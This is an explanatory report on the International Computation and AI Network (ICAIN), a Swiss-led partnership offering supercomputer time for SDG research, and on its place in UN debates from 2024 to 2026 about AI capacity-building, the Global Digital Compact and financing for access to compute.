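# ICAIN in United Nations Debates on AI Capacity-Building and Access to Computing Power, 2024–2026

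## The launch of ICAIN and its first presentation in Geneva, January to May 2024

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is a partnership of a foreign ministry, two universities, two computing centres and two research networks. Switzerland launched it at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 17 January 2024. It aims to give researchers who lack computing power, data or AI expertise access to those of its members, for projects that serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030. That year, UN member states were discussing the same shortage in negotiations on a Global Digital Compact, and an advisory body on AI was preparing recommendations to the Secretary-General.

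### Compute and AI capacity-building

Compute is processing power. An AI model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, a computer processes a large body of data many times, adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images, suit this work because it divides into small calculations that can run at the same time. The largest models need thousands of GPUs connected by a fast network. Adapting a finished model to a new language or crop takes far less compute, and answering a single question takes even less, but a service with many users still needs more than a university department's desktop machines.

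ETH Zurich (2024), the Swiss technical university that announced the network, said that the high cost of AI technology and a shortage of key components kept many would-be users, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, from using it. In the same announcement, Alexandre Fasel, state secretary at the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), added that private companies hold most of the capacity to develop generative AI, so they may first build what earns money quickly, at prices that users in low-income countries cannot pay. This capacity is also concentrated in a few regions, and ETH Zurich argued that developers there mostly ignore the languages and cultures of disadvantaged groups when they train models.

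Middle-income countries have the problem too. Fabro Steibel, director of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, told the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* session (2025) that Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres, half of Latin America's total, but only 0.2% of the world's computing power. In his view, a country needs access to computing power but does not have to own more machines. ICAIN rests on the same premise, which leaves countries that borrow computing power dependent on the lender's willingness to keep lending.

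UN bodies use the term "AI capacity-building" for helping countries gain the skills, compute, data, models and policies they need to use and govern AI, because hardware alone does little for a team that cannot use it. For example, a UNESCO programme offers students and young researchers from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Ukraine and small island states remote use of AI computers, technical training and mentoring. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, advertised the programme in 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that runs the AI for Good summits in Geneva, also uses the term broadly. Its *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024) lists storage and computing as one of seven factors in "AI readiness", alongside others such as open data, access to research and a community of developers. At that summit, ITU launched a fund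 with a little over $2 million in commitments, and sought contributions of computing time, data sets and expertise as well as money.

### The founders and the launch in Davos

The network was presented twice in Davos on the same day. At the World Economic Forum's *Press Conference*, titled "Swiss Supercomputer for the SDGs", the founders described it as a way to develop and test AI models for the SDGs and humanitarian aid. A twenty-minute session at AI House Davos followed at 13:40. According to Cyber Valley's *Launch of an international computation and AI network of excellence initiative* (2024), the session's programme covered use cases and a plan for the first year. The longer name in that title was used for some weeks before "of Excellence" was dropped.

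ICAIN had seven founders. The FDFA led the project through its Digitalisation Division and handled the diplomacy. ETH Zurich and its sister university in Lausanne, EPFL, contributed AI research. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which belongs to ETH Zurich, offered its new supercomputer, Alps. CSC, the Finnish IT Center for Science, hosts the supercomputer LUMI for a consortium. Its managing director, Kimmo Koski, said in LUMI's *World’s most powerful supercomputers support UN SDGs and global sustainability* (2024) that CSC was happy to offer LUMI's power "for yet another good purpose". He cited two language models, Poro 34B and OLMo, as proof that LUMI could do such work.

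The other two founders are networks of people. The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) links more than 1,000 scientists at leading institutions. Its president, Bernhard Schölkopf, promised in ELLIS's *Rebalancing the global AI landscape* (2024) to advise on how ICAIN's computing time is used. Data Science Africa, which trains and connects data scientists across the continent, was the only founder from among the intended users. It led a pilot on agriculture and climate change. Its board chair, Maina (2024), said in *Data Science Africa joins international partners* that its members would gain new openings for AI projects in Africa and the rest of the network would gain their expertise.

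ICAIN had members and computers at its launch but no settled budget. The founders set aside 2024 as an incubation phase to draft the rules of governance, work out how to coordinate, secure financing and start the first pilots. ETH Zurich expected the organisation to be in place by 2025. The founders also wanted more partners, including companies, foundations and international organisations, and would accept computing time or expertise in place of money.

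### How access was to work

ETH Zurich called the approach "bottom-up" because a research team starts with a problem it wants to solve and applies to ICAIN with a project. The project has to benefit society as a whole and advance the SDGs. If ICAIN accepts it, the team uses only the resources it cannot otherwise get. For example, a group in Kenya that already had thousands of photographs of diseased leaves, and agronomists who could label them, would ask for GPU time and perhaps help with software, and would do the rest itself. The results become public at the end, and the team must be open about the model and the data behind it.

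The rule about resources stretches scarce machine time over more projects and lets people with local knowledge choose the problem. But somebody has to judge what resources a team could have found elsewhere, which is hard when a group could rent a few GPUs for a month, but only at ruinous cost. The launch announcements did not specify who would decide, or how. Three weeks later, the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024) still listed the selection criteria and governance among the tasks for the year.

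In the same article, the FDFA reported that ICAIN had launched three pilot projects with Data Science Africa. The projects came out of a partnership between founders and cannot have gone through a selection process, because the selection criteria did not yet exist. Although Fasel used the present tense in saying "Thanks to ICAIN, we are closing this gap," this was a statement of intent in February 2024.

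### The two supercomputers

Alps and LUMI set the network apart from an ordinary research partnership. CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs* lists 2,688 nodes (the separate computers in the cluster) for Alps, each with four Nvidia Grace Hopper processors, for a total of 10,752. Each Grace Hopper combines an ordinary processor with a GPU. LUMI's GPU section has 2,928 nodes, each with four AMD MI250X GPUs, for a total of 11,712, according to CSCS's *CHRONOS Tier 0 Technical Guidelines 2024* (2024). The chips differ too much for these counts to show which machine is more powerful.

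CSCS was still installing Alps when the founders offered it in Davos, adding the nodes in steps between January and June 2024. ITPro's *Swiss supercomputer Alps comes online, aimed at complex AI development* reported that Alps came sixth in the June 2024 Top500, the world ranking of supercomputers, while running at about 60% of its planned size. The full machine was to reach about half an exaflop, or half a billion billion calculations a second.

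None of the launch announcements, from ETH Zurich, LUMI, ELLIS or the FDFA, specifies how much of this computing power was for ICAIN, either as a percentage or in GPU hours (one GPU hour is one GPU working for one hour). The director of CSCS, Thomas Schulthess, promised "open and fair access" and a key role for Alps in "such new AI-based initiatives", but did not commit the centre to a specific amount. LUMI, in Finland, serves a consortium, and CSCS's guidelines mention a "Swiss share" of it, so other users already had claims on the machine.

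The Swiss AI Initiative, which ETH Zurich and EPFL lead together and which uses the same hardware, had a commitment of more than 10 million GPU hours for a first phase that ran until September 2024. That is equivalent to using all 10,752 processors in Alps for about 39 days. Without a comparable figure for ICAIN, outsiders cannot tell whether "access to two of the world's most powerful supercomputers" meant weeks on a large cluster or occasional use of a few nodes. A few nodes might be enough for a team adapting a small model to a local crop, but they would be useless for training a large language model from scratch.

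### AI for Good, 30 May 2024

ICAIN's first major UN event was the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 30 and 31 May 2024. ITU organised it with more than 40 other UN agencies, Switzerland co-convened it, and over 5,000 people came. Fasel gave one of the opening speeches, which lasted a little over five minutes. Digital Watch's *Welcome remarks* (2024) contains a software-generated transcript of the speech, which misspells Fasel's first name as "Alexandar" and GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, as "GESTA". ITU's page *AI for Good Global Summit 2024* (2024) confirms Fasel's name and post.

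Fasel began by saying that countries differ widely in their access to data, algorithms, computing power and expertise, and that AI will widen the digital divide unless this changes. Switzerland had launched ICAIN to help. The network was meant to bring as many voices as possible into AI research and make solutions available to the whole planet, "for instance through access to supercomputers". Fasel called it "a shining example of Swiss science diplomacy", described GESDA as another, and said the project would not have been possible without the Swiss universities. Fasel had been the FDFA's special representative for science diplomacy before becoming state secretary in September 2023.

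The speech then turned to AI governance, which Fasel called "a broader task". It covered the Council of Europe's convention on AI, negotiated under a Swiss chair and open to all countries, and the Global Digital Compact, which Geneva's institutions were ready to help implement. Fasel used the phrase "useful blueprints for AI governance" only in this part of the speech, to describe two UN gatherings, AI for Good itself and the WSIS summit. The WSIS summit continues the work of the World Summit on the Information Society of 2003 and 2005.

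Fasel also announced a session on ICAIN for later that day. *Supercomputers for the SDGs*, ITU's description of the session recording, lists three speakers: Christian Wolfrum, vice president for research at ETH Zurich; Katharina Frey, deputy head of the FDFA's digital foreign policy division, who had moderated the session at AI House Davos; and Philippe Stoll, senior "techplomacy" delegate at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It does not report what they said.

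The ICRC was on the panel although it was not a founder, and its presence reflected the humanitarian aim stated at the Davos press conference. It also points to a difficulty with the access rules, since an organisation that works in wars may hold data it cannot safely make public. Nobody from Data Science Africa was listed, although Maina had spoken at both events in Davos. The Geneva audience therefore heard about the network from two of its Swiss founders and the ICRC, which is based in the city. ITU's description includes the usual notice that panellists' views are not ITU policy, so a place on the programme did not mean the UN endorsed the network.

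### Whether Switzerland offered ICAIN as a model

Fasel used one phrase to praise a Swiss project and the other to recommend a way for UN agencies to work together, with a passage on treaties and negotiations in between. The transcript therefore does not support the conclusion that Switzerland offered ICAIN to the UN as a blueprint. That confusion probably comes from the automatic summary Digital Watch printed below the transcript, which describes Swiss strategies as a model for steering AI, though Fasel did not use the word "model".

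ITU's own report on the summit is consistent with this. It quotes Fasel on the "useful blueprint", in an edited version that drops WSIS and leaves AI for Good as the only example. The report doesn't mention ICAIN, even in its chapter on new initiatives to bridge the AI divide, where it would have fit naturally. This is probably because the chapter covers projects that ITU runs or helps to run, rather than because of any judgement on ICAIN's merits.

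In early 2024 the founders asked others to join ICAIN. Wolfrum hoped to persuade more partners to "actively support us". Fasel told the FDFA's readers that access to the two supercomputers made ICAIN "unique", which is an odd description if the founders wanted others to copy it. The ministry also said openly that ICAIN served a national interest by highlighting Switzerland's role in AI research and Geneva's importance as a place to deal with AI.

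The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) has written that ICAIN relied on the analogy of a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The researcher Gary Marcus suggested the idea at AI for Good in 2017. The launch announcements do not mention CERN, and the likeness is loose because CERN built a laboratory for shared use, while ICAIN lends time on machines that its members also run for other purposes.

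On 5 April 2024, eleven weeks after Davos, the Swiss delegation in New York responded to the first full draft of the Compact. Its statement, *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2024), does not mention ICAIN, although the negotiations were the obvious place to propose it as a template. The delegation's main objection was that the draft would create new follow-up mechanisms for work that WSIS bodies and the UN's Internet Governance Forum already did. On AI, it asked for a thorough analysis of the gaps before anyone set up new entities. Switzerland's *Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), written nine months before ICAIN existed, had already urged the UN to build on existing structures and had listed support for AI for Good among the country's commitments.

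The absence of ICAIN from the April 2024 statement is weak evidence on its own, because this was an opening statement and the delegation said it would respond in detail on AI and digital divides at the first reading. Still, the government was warning against new bodies, so it had some reason not to promote ICAIN as a model for one when the network was only months old and lacked finished rules and secure funding.

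That reticence had ended by 2025, when Switzerland, in its comments on the zero draft for the twenty-year review of WSIS, listed ICAIN as one of two "existing successful efforts" on which the UN text could build, in ICAIN's case to ease the scarcity of computing power. In the same passage, Switzerland used the word "model" for the other effort, an open language model named Apertus, rather than for ICAIN.

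## The UN advisory body's report and the Global Digital Compact, September 2024

In September 2024, eight months after ICAIN's launch, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General mentioned it in a report on how the world should govern AI. The mention is one sentence within a proposal for a much larger network. Three days after the report came out, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which included only parts of the experts' proposals.

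### The Advisory Body and its view of the compute gap

The Secretary-General proposed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in 2020 and set it up in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024. The members called the final report a majority consensus, so none of them has to endorse every point. Donors to the work included Switzerland and Finland, the home countries of ICAIN's two computing centres, along with nine other governments and the European Union.

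Five of the report's seven recommendations deal with governance: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a framework for training data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The other two, a capacity development network and a global fund, address the shortage that ICAIN was meant to ease.

The members argued that a country needs talent, compute and data to benefit from AI. They wrote that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters "capable of training large AI models" was in a developing country, and that only one African country appeared in the top 300. Two countries had half of the world's hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that cloud companies use.

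The top-100 figure comes from the Top500, which ranks supercomputers rather than AI computing capacity. In a footnote the members called it a "proxy indicator", because most of the machines on it have no GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI. The list also omits many of the clusters on which companies train their largest models, since owners enter their machines voluntarily. The figure also depends on which countries count as developing, a term the members did not define. UN economists put China in that group, and it had machines in the top 20 at the time. The figure is good evidence that supercomputers are concentrated in a few places, but it cannot show how much AI compute any country lacks.

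Another footnote describes a company in the global South that spent $70 million renting GPUs for a three-month training run of a language model. The members thought that owning the chips would have cost many times less, but most developers still rent from cloud companies. Computing capacity elsewhere can sit idle or become outdated before it is fully used. The members saw value in using this spare capacity, but added that without talent and data "compute alone is of no value".

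Their survey of experts supports that warning. In August 2024 the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy invited more than 1,000 people, and about 120 in 38 countries responded. Roughly 70 who knew the conditions in poorer countries rated 13 possible barriers there, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Poor technological and communications infrastructure averaged 4.46 and lack of access to compute 4.44, effectively a tie in so small a group. Training people to build models (4.38), keeping them in the country afterwards (4.37) and training people to use existing models (4.30) followed closely. Lack of international governance and standards, the Advisory Body's own subject, came last at 3.71. The envoy's office found most of the respondents through UN networks, so the ratings are the opinions of a particular group and do not measure need.

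### The capacity development network

Recommendation 4 was to link UN-affiliated centres in a network that would share expertise, compute and training data. The network would connect existing regional and global programmes, help them work in compatible ways, and train public officials to govern AI. The function closest to ICAIN's purpose would be to supply trainers, compute and data to researchers and social entrepreneurs who wanted to apply AI to a local problem of public interest.

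The Advisory Body listed four ways to do this last task. Access protocols would set out how a team short of compute could train or adapt a model on someone else's computers. Sandboxes, or closed test environments, would let the team try out a system before anyone depended on it. Online courses would serve students, young researchers, entrepreneurs and officials. Fellowships would temporarily place promising people in universities or technology companies.

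The members wanted at least one or two centres, or "nodes", in each region of the world. Some would host computing clusters and others would lead on training or testing. Universities and companies could join through the nearest node. The proposed AI office in the Secretariat would link the nodes and help to broker access to compute by matching teams that needed computing hours with centres that had some to spare.

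Owners would share time on their machines, as early computer users did. Supercomputer centres build for peak demand, so their machines have free hours at other times. The members named two obstacles. Urgent work, such as weather forecasting, has to take priority over guests' jobs. Hardware also differs between centres, and software written for one machine may not run well on another. ICAIN had this problem among its own members, since Alps uses Nvidia chips and LUMI uses AMD chips.

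The Advisory Body called the resulting network a "distributed-CERN". It wanted to pool money, talent and equipment as CERN does, but without a single site. Machines would stay with their owners in many countries, and outsiders would access them under common rules. The Advisory Body described the network as a catalyst for national centres and "not as a concentrator of hardware, talent and data". Later in the report, it conceded that the comparison with CERN has limits, because AI needs a more distributed approach than experimental physics does.

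ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the description of ICAIN as a "CERN for AI", but the advisory body's 2024 report uses the phrase for the proposed UN network, two paragraphs after mentioning ICAIN.

### What the Advisory Body wrote about ICAIN

After arguing for one strategy across a chain of collaborating centres instead of disconnected projects, the report says in paragraph 150 that emerging initiatives "such as" ICAIN "can help to create the initial critical mass for this strategy". Such a network is worth joining only once it has enough computers, data and people to share, and ICAIN could contribute its members' supercomputers and research contacts at the start.

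The passage treats ICAIN as an early contributor rather than as the model for the network. The members did not recommend that the UN copy ICAIN's membership, its way of choosing projects or its rules, which the founders were still drafting. The network they described had features that ICAIN lacked, including UN affiliation and nodes in every region. The passage mentions no offer of computing time from ICAIN and no request for any.

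The dates make it even less likely that ICAIN was the template for the network. According to the final report, the interim report of December 2023 had already proposed international collaboration on "data, compute and talent" for the SDGs and had drawn lessons from CERN. The founders launched ICAIN a month later and must already have been preparing it in December, so ideas may have passed between the two groups, but nothing in the final report indicates that the network originated with the Swiss project.

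The report does not name ICAIN anywhere else. The executive summary repeats Recommendation 4 in full but does not mention ICAIN, the chapter on the fund omits it, and the list of abbreviations has no entry for it. The members gave a more definite role to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative, suggesting that its two centres of expertise join the UN in supporting the network.

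### The global fund

Recommendation 5 was to create a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning that every country should have some minimum capacity, however far ahead the leaders are. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute money or in-kind support, such as computing time, models, data sets and training. The fund would pass these on, partly through the capacity development network. It would pay for shared computing, test environments, tools for safety and governance, data sets, and a library of models for the SDGs. It would also monitor what the spending achieved.

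The members said that a "relatively modest" fund could help create shared infrastructure for training small and medium-sized models, for instance to train farmers in their own language. Developers could also use this infrastructure to adapt open models with local data. The members did not intend the fund to guarantee computing resources "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire", and they added that more compute might not always be the answer.

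The advisory body's members put the need at between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions. They gave no calculation for this range in the report, noting only that it was less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. At the lower end, five $70 million training runs would use up the whole year's budget, which explains why the members aimed at smaller models.

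Existing UN funds were much smaller. The Joint SDG Fund, which supports UN work on all the goals, took in $57.7 million in 2023. Its digital transformation stream, which opened that year, had financed one $250,000 project, shared between ITU and the UN Development Programme. The lower estimate for the AI fund is 1,400 times that amount. The World Bank's Digital Development Partnership was much larger, with $10.7 billion invested in more than 80 countries by the end of 2022, but it focused on broadband, public digital infrastructure and data.

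According to the same comparison, private donors had given the Joint SDG Fund $83,155 in total since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or in 2024 up to the time of writing. This matters for the AI fund's chances because that fund was to rely partly on companies. Companies may find it easier to donate spare computing time than cash, but the members offered no evidence that companies would donate as much as the fund needed.

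### ICAIN compared with the two proposals

| | ICAIN, as launched | Capacity development network | Global fund for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Supercomputers in Switzerland and Finland; a partner network in Africa | One or two nodes in each region | No fixed site; could finance shared machines |
| Governance | Seven founders, still drafting the rules in 2024 | UN-affiliated centres, linked by an AI office | Independent board with members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies |
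| Users | Research teams with projects for the SDGs | Researchers, social entrepreneurs, students and officials | Developers in countries without enough capacity or money |
| Training of officials | Not among the aims announced at launch | A core task | Indirect, through money for the network |
| Funding | No settled budget; members' computing time and expertise | Partly from the global fund | $350 million to $1 billion a year, in money and in kind |

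ICAIN closely matches one part of the network, the supply of compute and expertise to researchers. The largest gap is in training officials. The Advisory Body wanted the AI office's early work on the network to focus on officials and social entrepreneurs, while ICAIN was designed for research teams. The two differ less on governance than they appear to, because the Advisory Body also left the network's structure for the AI office to define in its first year.

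A hypothetical example shows how the routes would differ in practice. A university group in Malawi wants to adapt an open speech-recognition model to Chichewa so that farmers can ask questions by phone. The group has recordings and linguists but no suitable cluster, and it needs about 2,000 GPU hours. One four-GPU node of Alps could do the work in three weeks.

The group would apply to ICAIN with its project and, if accepted, get computing time on Alps or LUMI and perhaps advice from one of the members.

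Under the proposed network, the group would go to the nearest node. If that node had no free GPUs, the AI office could look for spare hours at another centre. Under the access protocols, the group would not have to negotiate terms with each owner. The group's job might have to stop whenever the host needed the machine, so the group would save its progress regularly and resume later. It could then test the model in a sandbox before farmers used it.

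The fund would probably help the group indirectly, by paying a centre for the hours or passing on hours a company had donated. If the fund had financed a shared machine, the group might owe a fee, since the members expected "reasonable usage fees" to help cover running costs. They did not say whether a team could apply to the fund directly. In September 2024 the network and the fund were still proposals, so only ICAIN had machines to offer.

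### Criticism of the capacity proposals

In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”*, Timcke (2024) objected that the Advisory Body had drawn attention away from the physical side of AI: where the data centres are, whose laws apply to them and who controls them. Timcke, a researcher at the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, doubted that appeals to shared commitments could settle these questions. He also found that the final report gave less prominence than the interim report to the widening technological gap between countries and the concentration of power in the AI industry, and he saw no concerted effort to steer investment towards the global South.

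The last charge is too strong, because the Advisory Body did propose a fund for countries without capacity, as Timcke noted. His point about control is harder to answer, because borrowers would depend on the lender as much under the proposed network as they do under ICAIN. Regional nodes would help only if some had substantial clusters of their own, and the members did not say which nodes would have them.

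The advisory body's members wrote that wider access to the infrastructure for developing and testing models would help address the "disproportionate power" of a handful of technology companies, and that the network should stimulate national centres of excellence. They said they approached the fund "with humility", given the market forces and geopolitical rivalry working against it. They were therefore aware of the problem, but they chose proposals that governments might accept and that left ownership of data centres unchanged.

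### What governments took into the Compact

UN member states adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on international cooperation. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* describes a difficult end to the negotiations, in which more than ten states broke the "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline, and Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact at the opening of the summit.

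An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), credits the Advisory Body's recommendations with inspiring the Compact. The final report came out too late to have much effect on the Compact, which diplomats had been negotiating since the spring. But the diplomats must have known of the report's contents earlier, because the Compact refers to the proposed fund by name.

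In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments made their firmest commitments on the proposals that cost least. They committed to establishing a scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance, and they set out a procedure for agreeing the details. The wording on capacity-building is weaker. Governments "encourage" international partnerships that increase access to open models, training data and compute. They will "leverage" existing UN and multi-stakeholder mechanisms to build high-performance computing skills in developing countries, and "promote" cooperation on affordable compute and representative data sets. These paragraphs do not specify a sum of money or an amount of computing time, and they do not mention the capacity development network.

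The Compact does not name ICAIN either. It does name other programmes, such as Giga, a project of ITU and UNICEF to connect schools to the internet, so there was no general rule against naming programmes. ICAIN would fit easily under the partnerships that the Compact encourages, and the Compact's preference for existing mechanisms is close to what Switzerland had asked for in April. But dozens of other programmes would fit there too, and such general wording gives none of them a mandate.

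The governments plan to check their progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027 (ITU, *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*).

Governments asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, rather than creating the global fund that the Advisory Body had recommended. They stressed the need for greater investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". The options were to take the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund into account and to complement existing UN funding mechanisms. This wording left governments free to reject a new fund and committed nobody to paying into one. They wanted the options before the end of the General Assembly's seventy-ninth session, in September 2025. The Secretary-General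 responded with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), dated 2 July 2025.

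## The Secretary-General's financing report and the AI for Good summit, July 2025

In his financing report of 2 July 2025 (A/79/966), the Secretary-General again proposed the global fund that governments had left out of the Compact. Six days later the AI for Good summit opened in Geneva, where Swiss officials presented ICAIN for a second year. ICAIN lends time on machines in Europe, which did not fit well with the Secretary-General's aim that every country have some computing capacity of its own.

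### Five tiers and a minimum capacity

The United Nations report defines five tiers of "AI maturity" based on a country's compute, data, skilled workers, national strategy, international ties and digital economy. It does not assign any named country to a tier.

| Tier | Compute | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Very little, with unstable power and unreliable connections | Almost none; most countries have no national strategy |
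| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic machines in universities or government institutions | Pilots in health, education and agriculture |
| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized national data centres or clusters | First start-ups; government carries out its strategy |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | National platforms and advanced cloud services | Wide use by government and business |
| 4, "AI developers" | Large domestic capacity | Companies and institutes build foundation models |

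Who might pay depends on the tier. Investors expect too little return in tiers 0 and 1, so countries in those tiers need grants, aid or their own tax revenue. Development loans become realistic in higher tiers, and private capital finances much of tier 4.

The Secretary-General proposed a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for tier 0, consisting of enough skills, compute, data and models to experiment safely, along with a national strategy and international collaboration. A country with this minimum could try AI in public services, write informed rules for it and give trained people a reason to stay. The report doesn't specify the number of GPUs or the cost per country. The strategy would be new for many governments, since 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had none in 2024.

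ICAIN suits tier 1 better than tier 0 because it depends on research teams that already have a problem to work on, data and people who can program. Ciira wa Maina, the Kenyan professor who chairs Data Science Africa, told the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS that his laboratory had talented engineers and good local data, but that access to computing had been "a constant issue" (Russo, 2026). Few teams in a tier 0 country would have such engineers and data, and the Secretary-General wanted the fund to start with those countries.

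### The fund and the matching of gifts

The proposed Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. That works out to between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year. The Advisory Body had suggested $350 million to $1 billion, including in-kind contributions, which the Secretary-General now put under a separate mechanism. The proposal does not give the number of countries or the cost for each, so outsiders cannot check the new figure.

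Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. The United Nations report also lists more unusual sources, such as bonds that donors repay over many years and debt cancellation in exchange for spending on AI. Large technology platforms could choose to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions, but even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions.

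The Secretary-General had some reason to want a new fund despite recent funding announcements. An African summit had resolved to create a $60 billion fund, for example, but several such announcements did not identify a source for the money. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing.

ICAIN would fit most easily under the mechanism for gifts in kind, which, according to paragraph 57, would match offers of training, data sets and computing credits with countries that asked for them. One item on the list is a "distributed approach" to providing secure compute "for experimental purposes", and hours on Alps or LUMI would qualify. Experimental use would not cover a farm advice service with a million users, which would need compute every day.

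Companies could join by selling services at cost or below market rates, and in return would get access to new markets and talent. This arrangement could tie countries to one supplier. In *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)*, a brief for a group of think tanks that advises the G20, Kerimi named "vendor lock in" among the dangers that donors need to coordinate against. The matching mechanism's one safeguard is that the receiving country makes the request.

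### Linked centres and a global hub

In paragraph 62, the Secretary-General invited member states to consider creating "centres for exchange and cooperation" and offering them to a network with UN support. The network would channel gifts from universities, companies and governments. The Advisory Body had wanted one or two centres in every region, but the Secretary-General left governments to volunteer, with no guarantee that centres would open where the need was greatest. Saudi Arabia and Kenya took up the idea at an event in New York that September, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* (2025).

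The UN's trade and development body proposed a similar global hub to build AI capacity, help technology move between countries and coordinate technical assistance (UNCTAD, 2025). It suggested the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network as a possible model. The Centre takes requests from developing countries and finds organisations to carry them out, so a hub on this model would need a good directory of organisations and a budget more than its own supercomputer.

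The main text of the financing report does not name ICAIN, though it describes four other programmes, including ITU's AI Skills Coalition, as examples of useful non-financial support. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* page lists five reference documents that accompany the report. One is an overview of financing announcements from 2020 to 2025, where a mention of ICAIN would be most likely. Another covers the UN system's own activities, which do not include ICAIN.

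### Local or shared machines

In his United Nations report, the Secretary-General called it "critical" that countries establish minimum compute infrastructure, with data storage, for public and private users, citing national autonomy, local innovation and resilience. A health ministry, for instance, could keep patient records on a machine under its own country's law. A start-up could use the machine without presenting its product as research for the SDGs, and local technicians would learn to run it.

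Small computers have also become more useful. In the University of Cambridge's *AI weather forecasting initiative to strengthen climate resilience in West Africa*, a member of a West African forecasting project says that tasks which once needed a supercomputer "can now run on a laptop". *Cost-Effective ECMWF AIFS Ensemble Inference for Subseasonal Forecasting in East Africa* (Koech, Kalladath and colleagues, 2026) presents a low-cost way for regional climate centres to run a European AI weather model. But both cases involve running models that had already been trained on much larger machines.

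Sharing has the advantage here because a team may need hundreds of GPUs for a month and then hardly any for a year. A country that bought them would have to power, cool and staff them throughout, which is hard where the electricity supply is unstable. The Oxford white paper *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) adds that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen, while the amount used to train the most advanced models keeps growing exponentially. A modest national cluster may therefore be enough to adapt and run existing models, but it will fall further behind the frontier.

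The main objection to sharing computing power is that it makes users dependent on the providers. A Kenyan team using Alps can lose access if CSCS changes its priorities or the Swiss government loses interest. ICAIN's founders promised no fixed number of computing hours at the launch, and they also decide which projects are accepted.

One reply is that owning a machine does not make a country independent. Switzerland has the Alps supercomputer, which uses American chips, and has spent millions to reduce its reliance on American technology companies. Yet for many, true sovereignty in AI still "remains out of reach", according to *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* (Ibrahim, 2025). If a rich country with one of the world's largest supercomputers has this problem, a small cluster will not solve it for a poor one.

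A better reply, at least for ICAIN's purposes, is that borrowers can keep what they make. A team that trains a model on Alps can take it home and use it without Alps, though it will need a large machine again to retrain it. People also keep their skills. In the ETH Board's interview *Big Tech is not the problem*, Maina said that few African students could train on supercomputers because the continent had so few, and that ICAIN was working to change this. Asked whether the students would leave once trained, he said that some always would, and that the remedy was to train enough people for the system to cope.

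In paragraph 23, the Secretary-General suggests "a minimal local compute capacity supplemented by cloud-based solutions" as the most viable first step for countries in tiers 0 and 1. ICAIN could provide some of the supplementary computing, for occasional large jobs, but it does not supply the local capacity. Like ICAIN, commercial cloud services would leave a country dependent on a foreign owner, though a paying customer has a contract and may therefore have more recourse than a user of a donated machine.

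### The Swiss speeches

Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, was due to open the summit on 8 July but had to cancel, and the deputy state secretary of foreign affairs read the speech. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025), the speech mentioned ICAIN directly after the Council of Europe's AI convention and the Global Digital Compact, and called all three "building blocks for the inclusive digital world". The first two are agreements between governments, whereas ICAIN is a partnership with a handful of members. The speech also announced 269 million Swiss francs for "international Geneva", the city's community of UN bodies and other organisations, but allotted none of it to ICAIN.

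Two days later, a twenty-minute session covered both ICAIN and a new Swiss language model. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025) mostly renders ICAIN as "ICANN", the name of the organisation that manages internet domain names.

State Secretary Bernard Maissen, who directed the Federal Office of Communications, said that Switzerland was working at the UN to implement the Compact's provisions on AI. He argued that "all this multilateral talk is not enough" unless research institutions also delivered technology, and introduced ICAIN as one of two Swiss initiatives that did. He connected ICAIN to the Compact as practical work alongside the diplomacy, but did not say that the UN had given it a role in carrying out the Compact. He said that ICAIN had projects under way, was taking shape as an organisation, and was looking for partners of many kinds.

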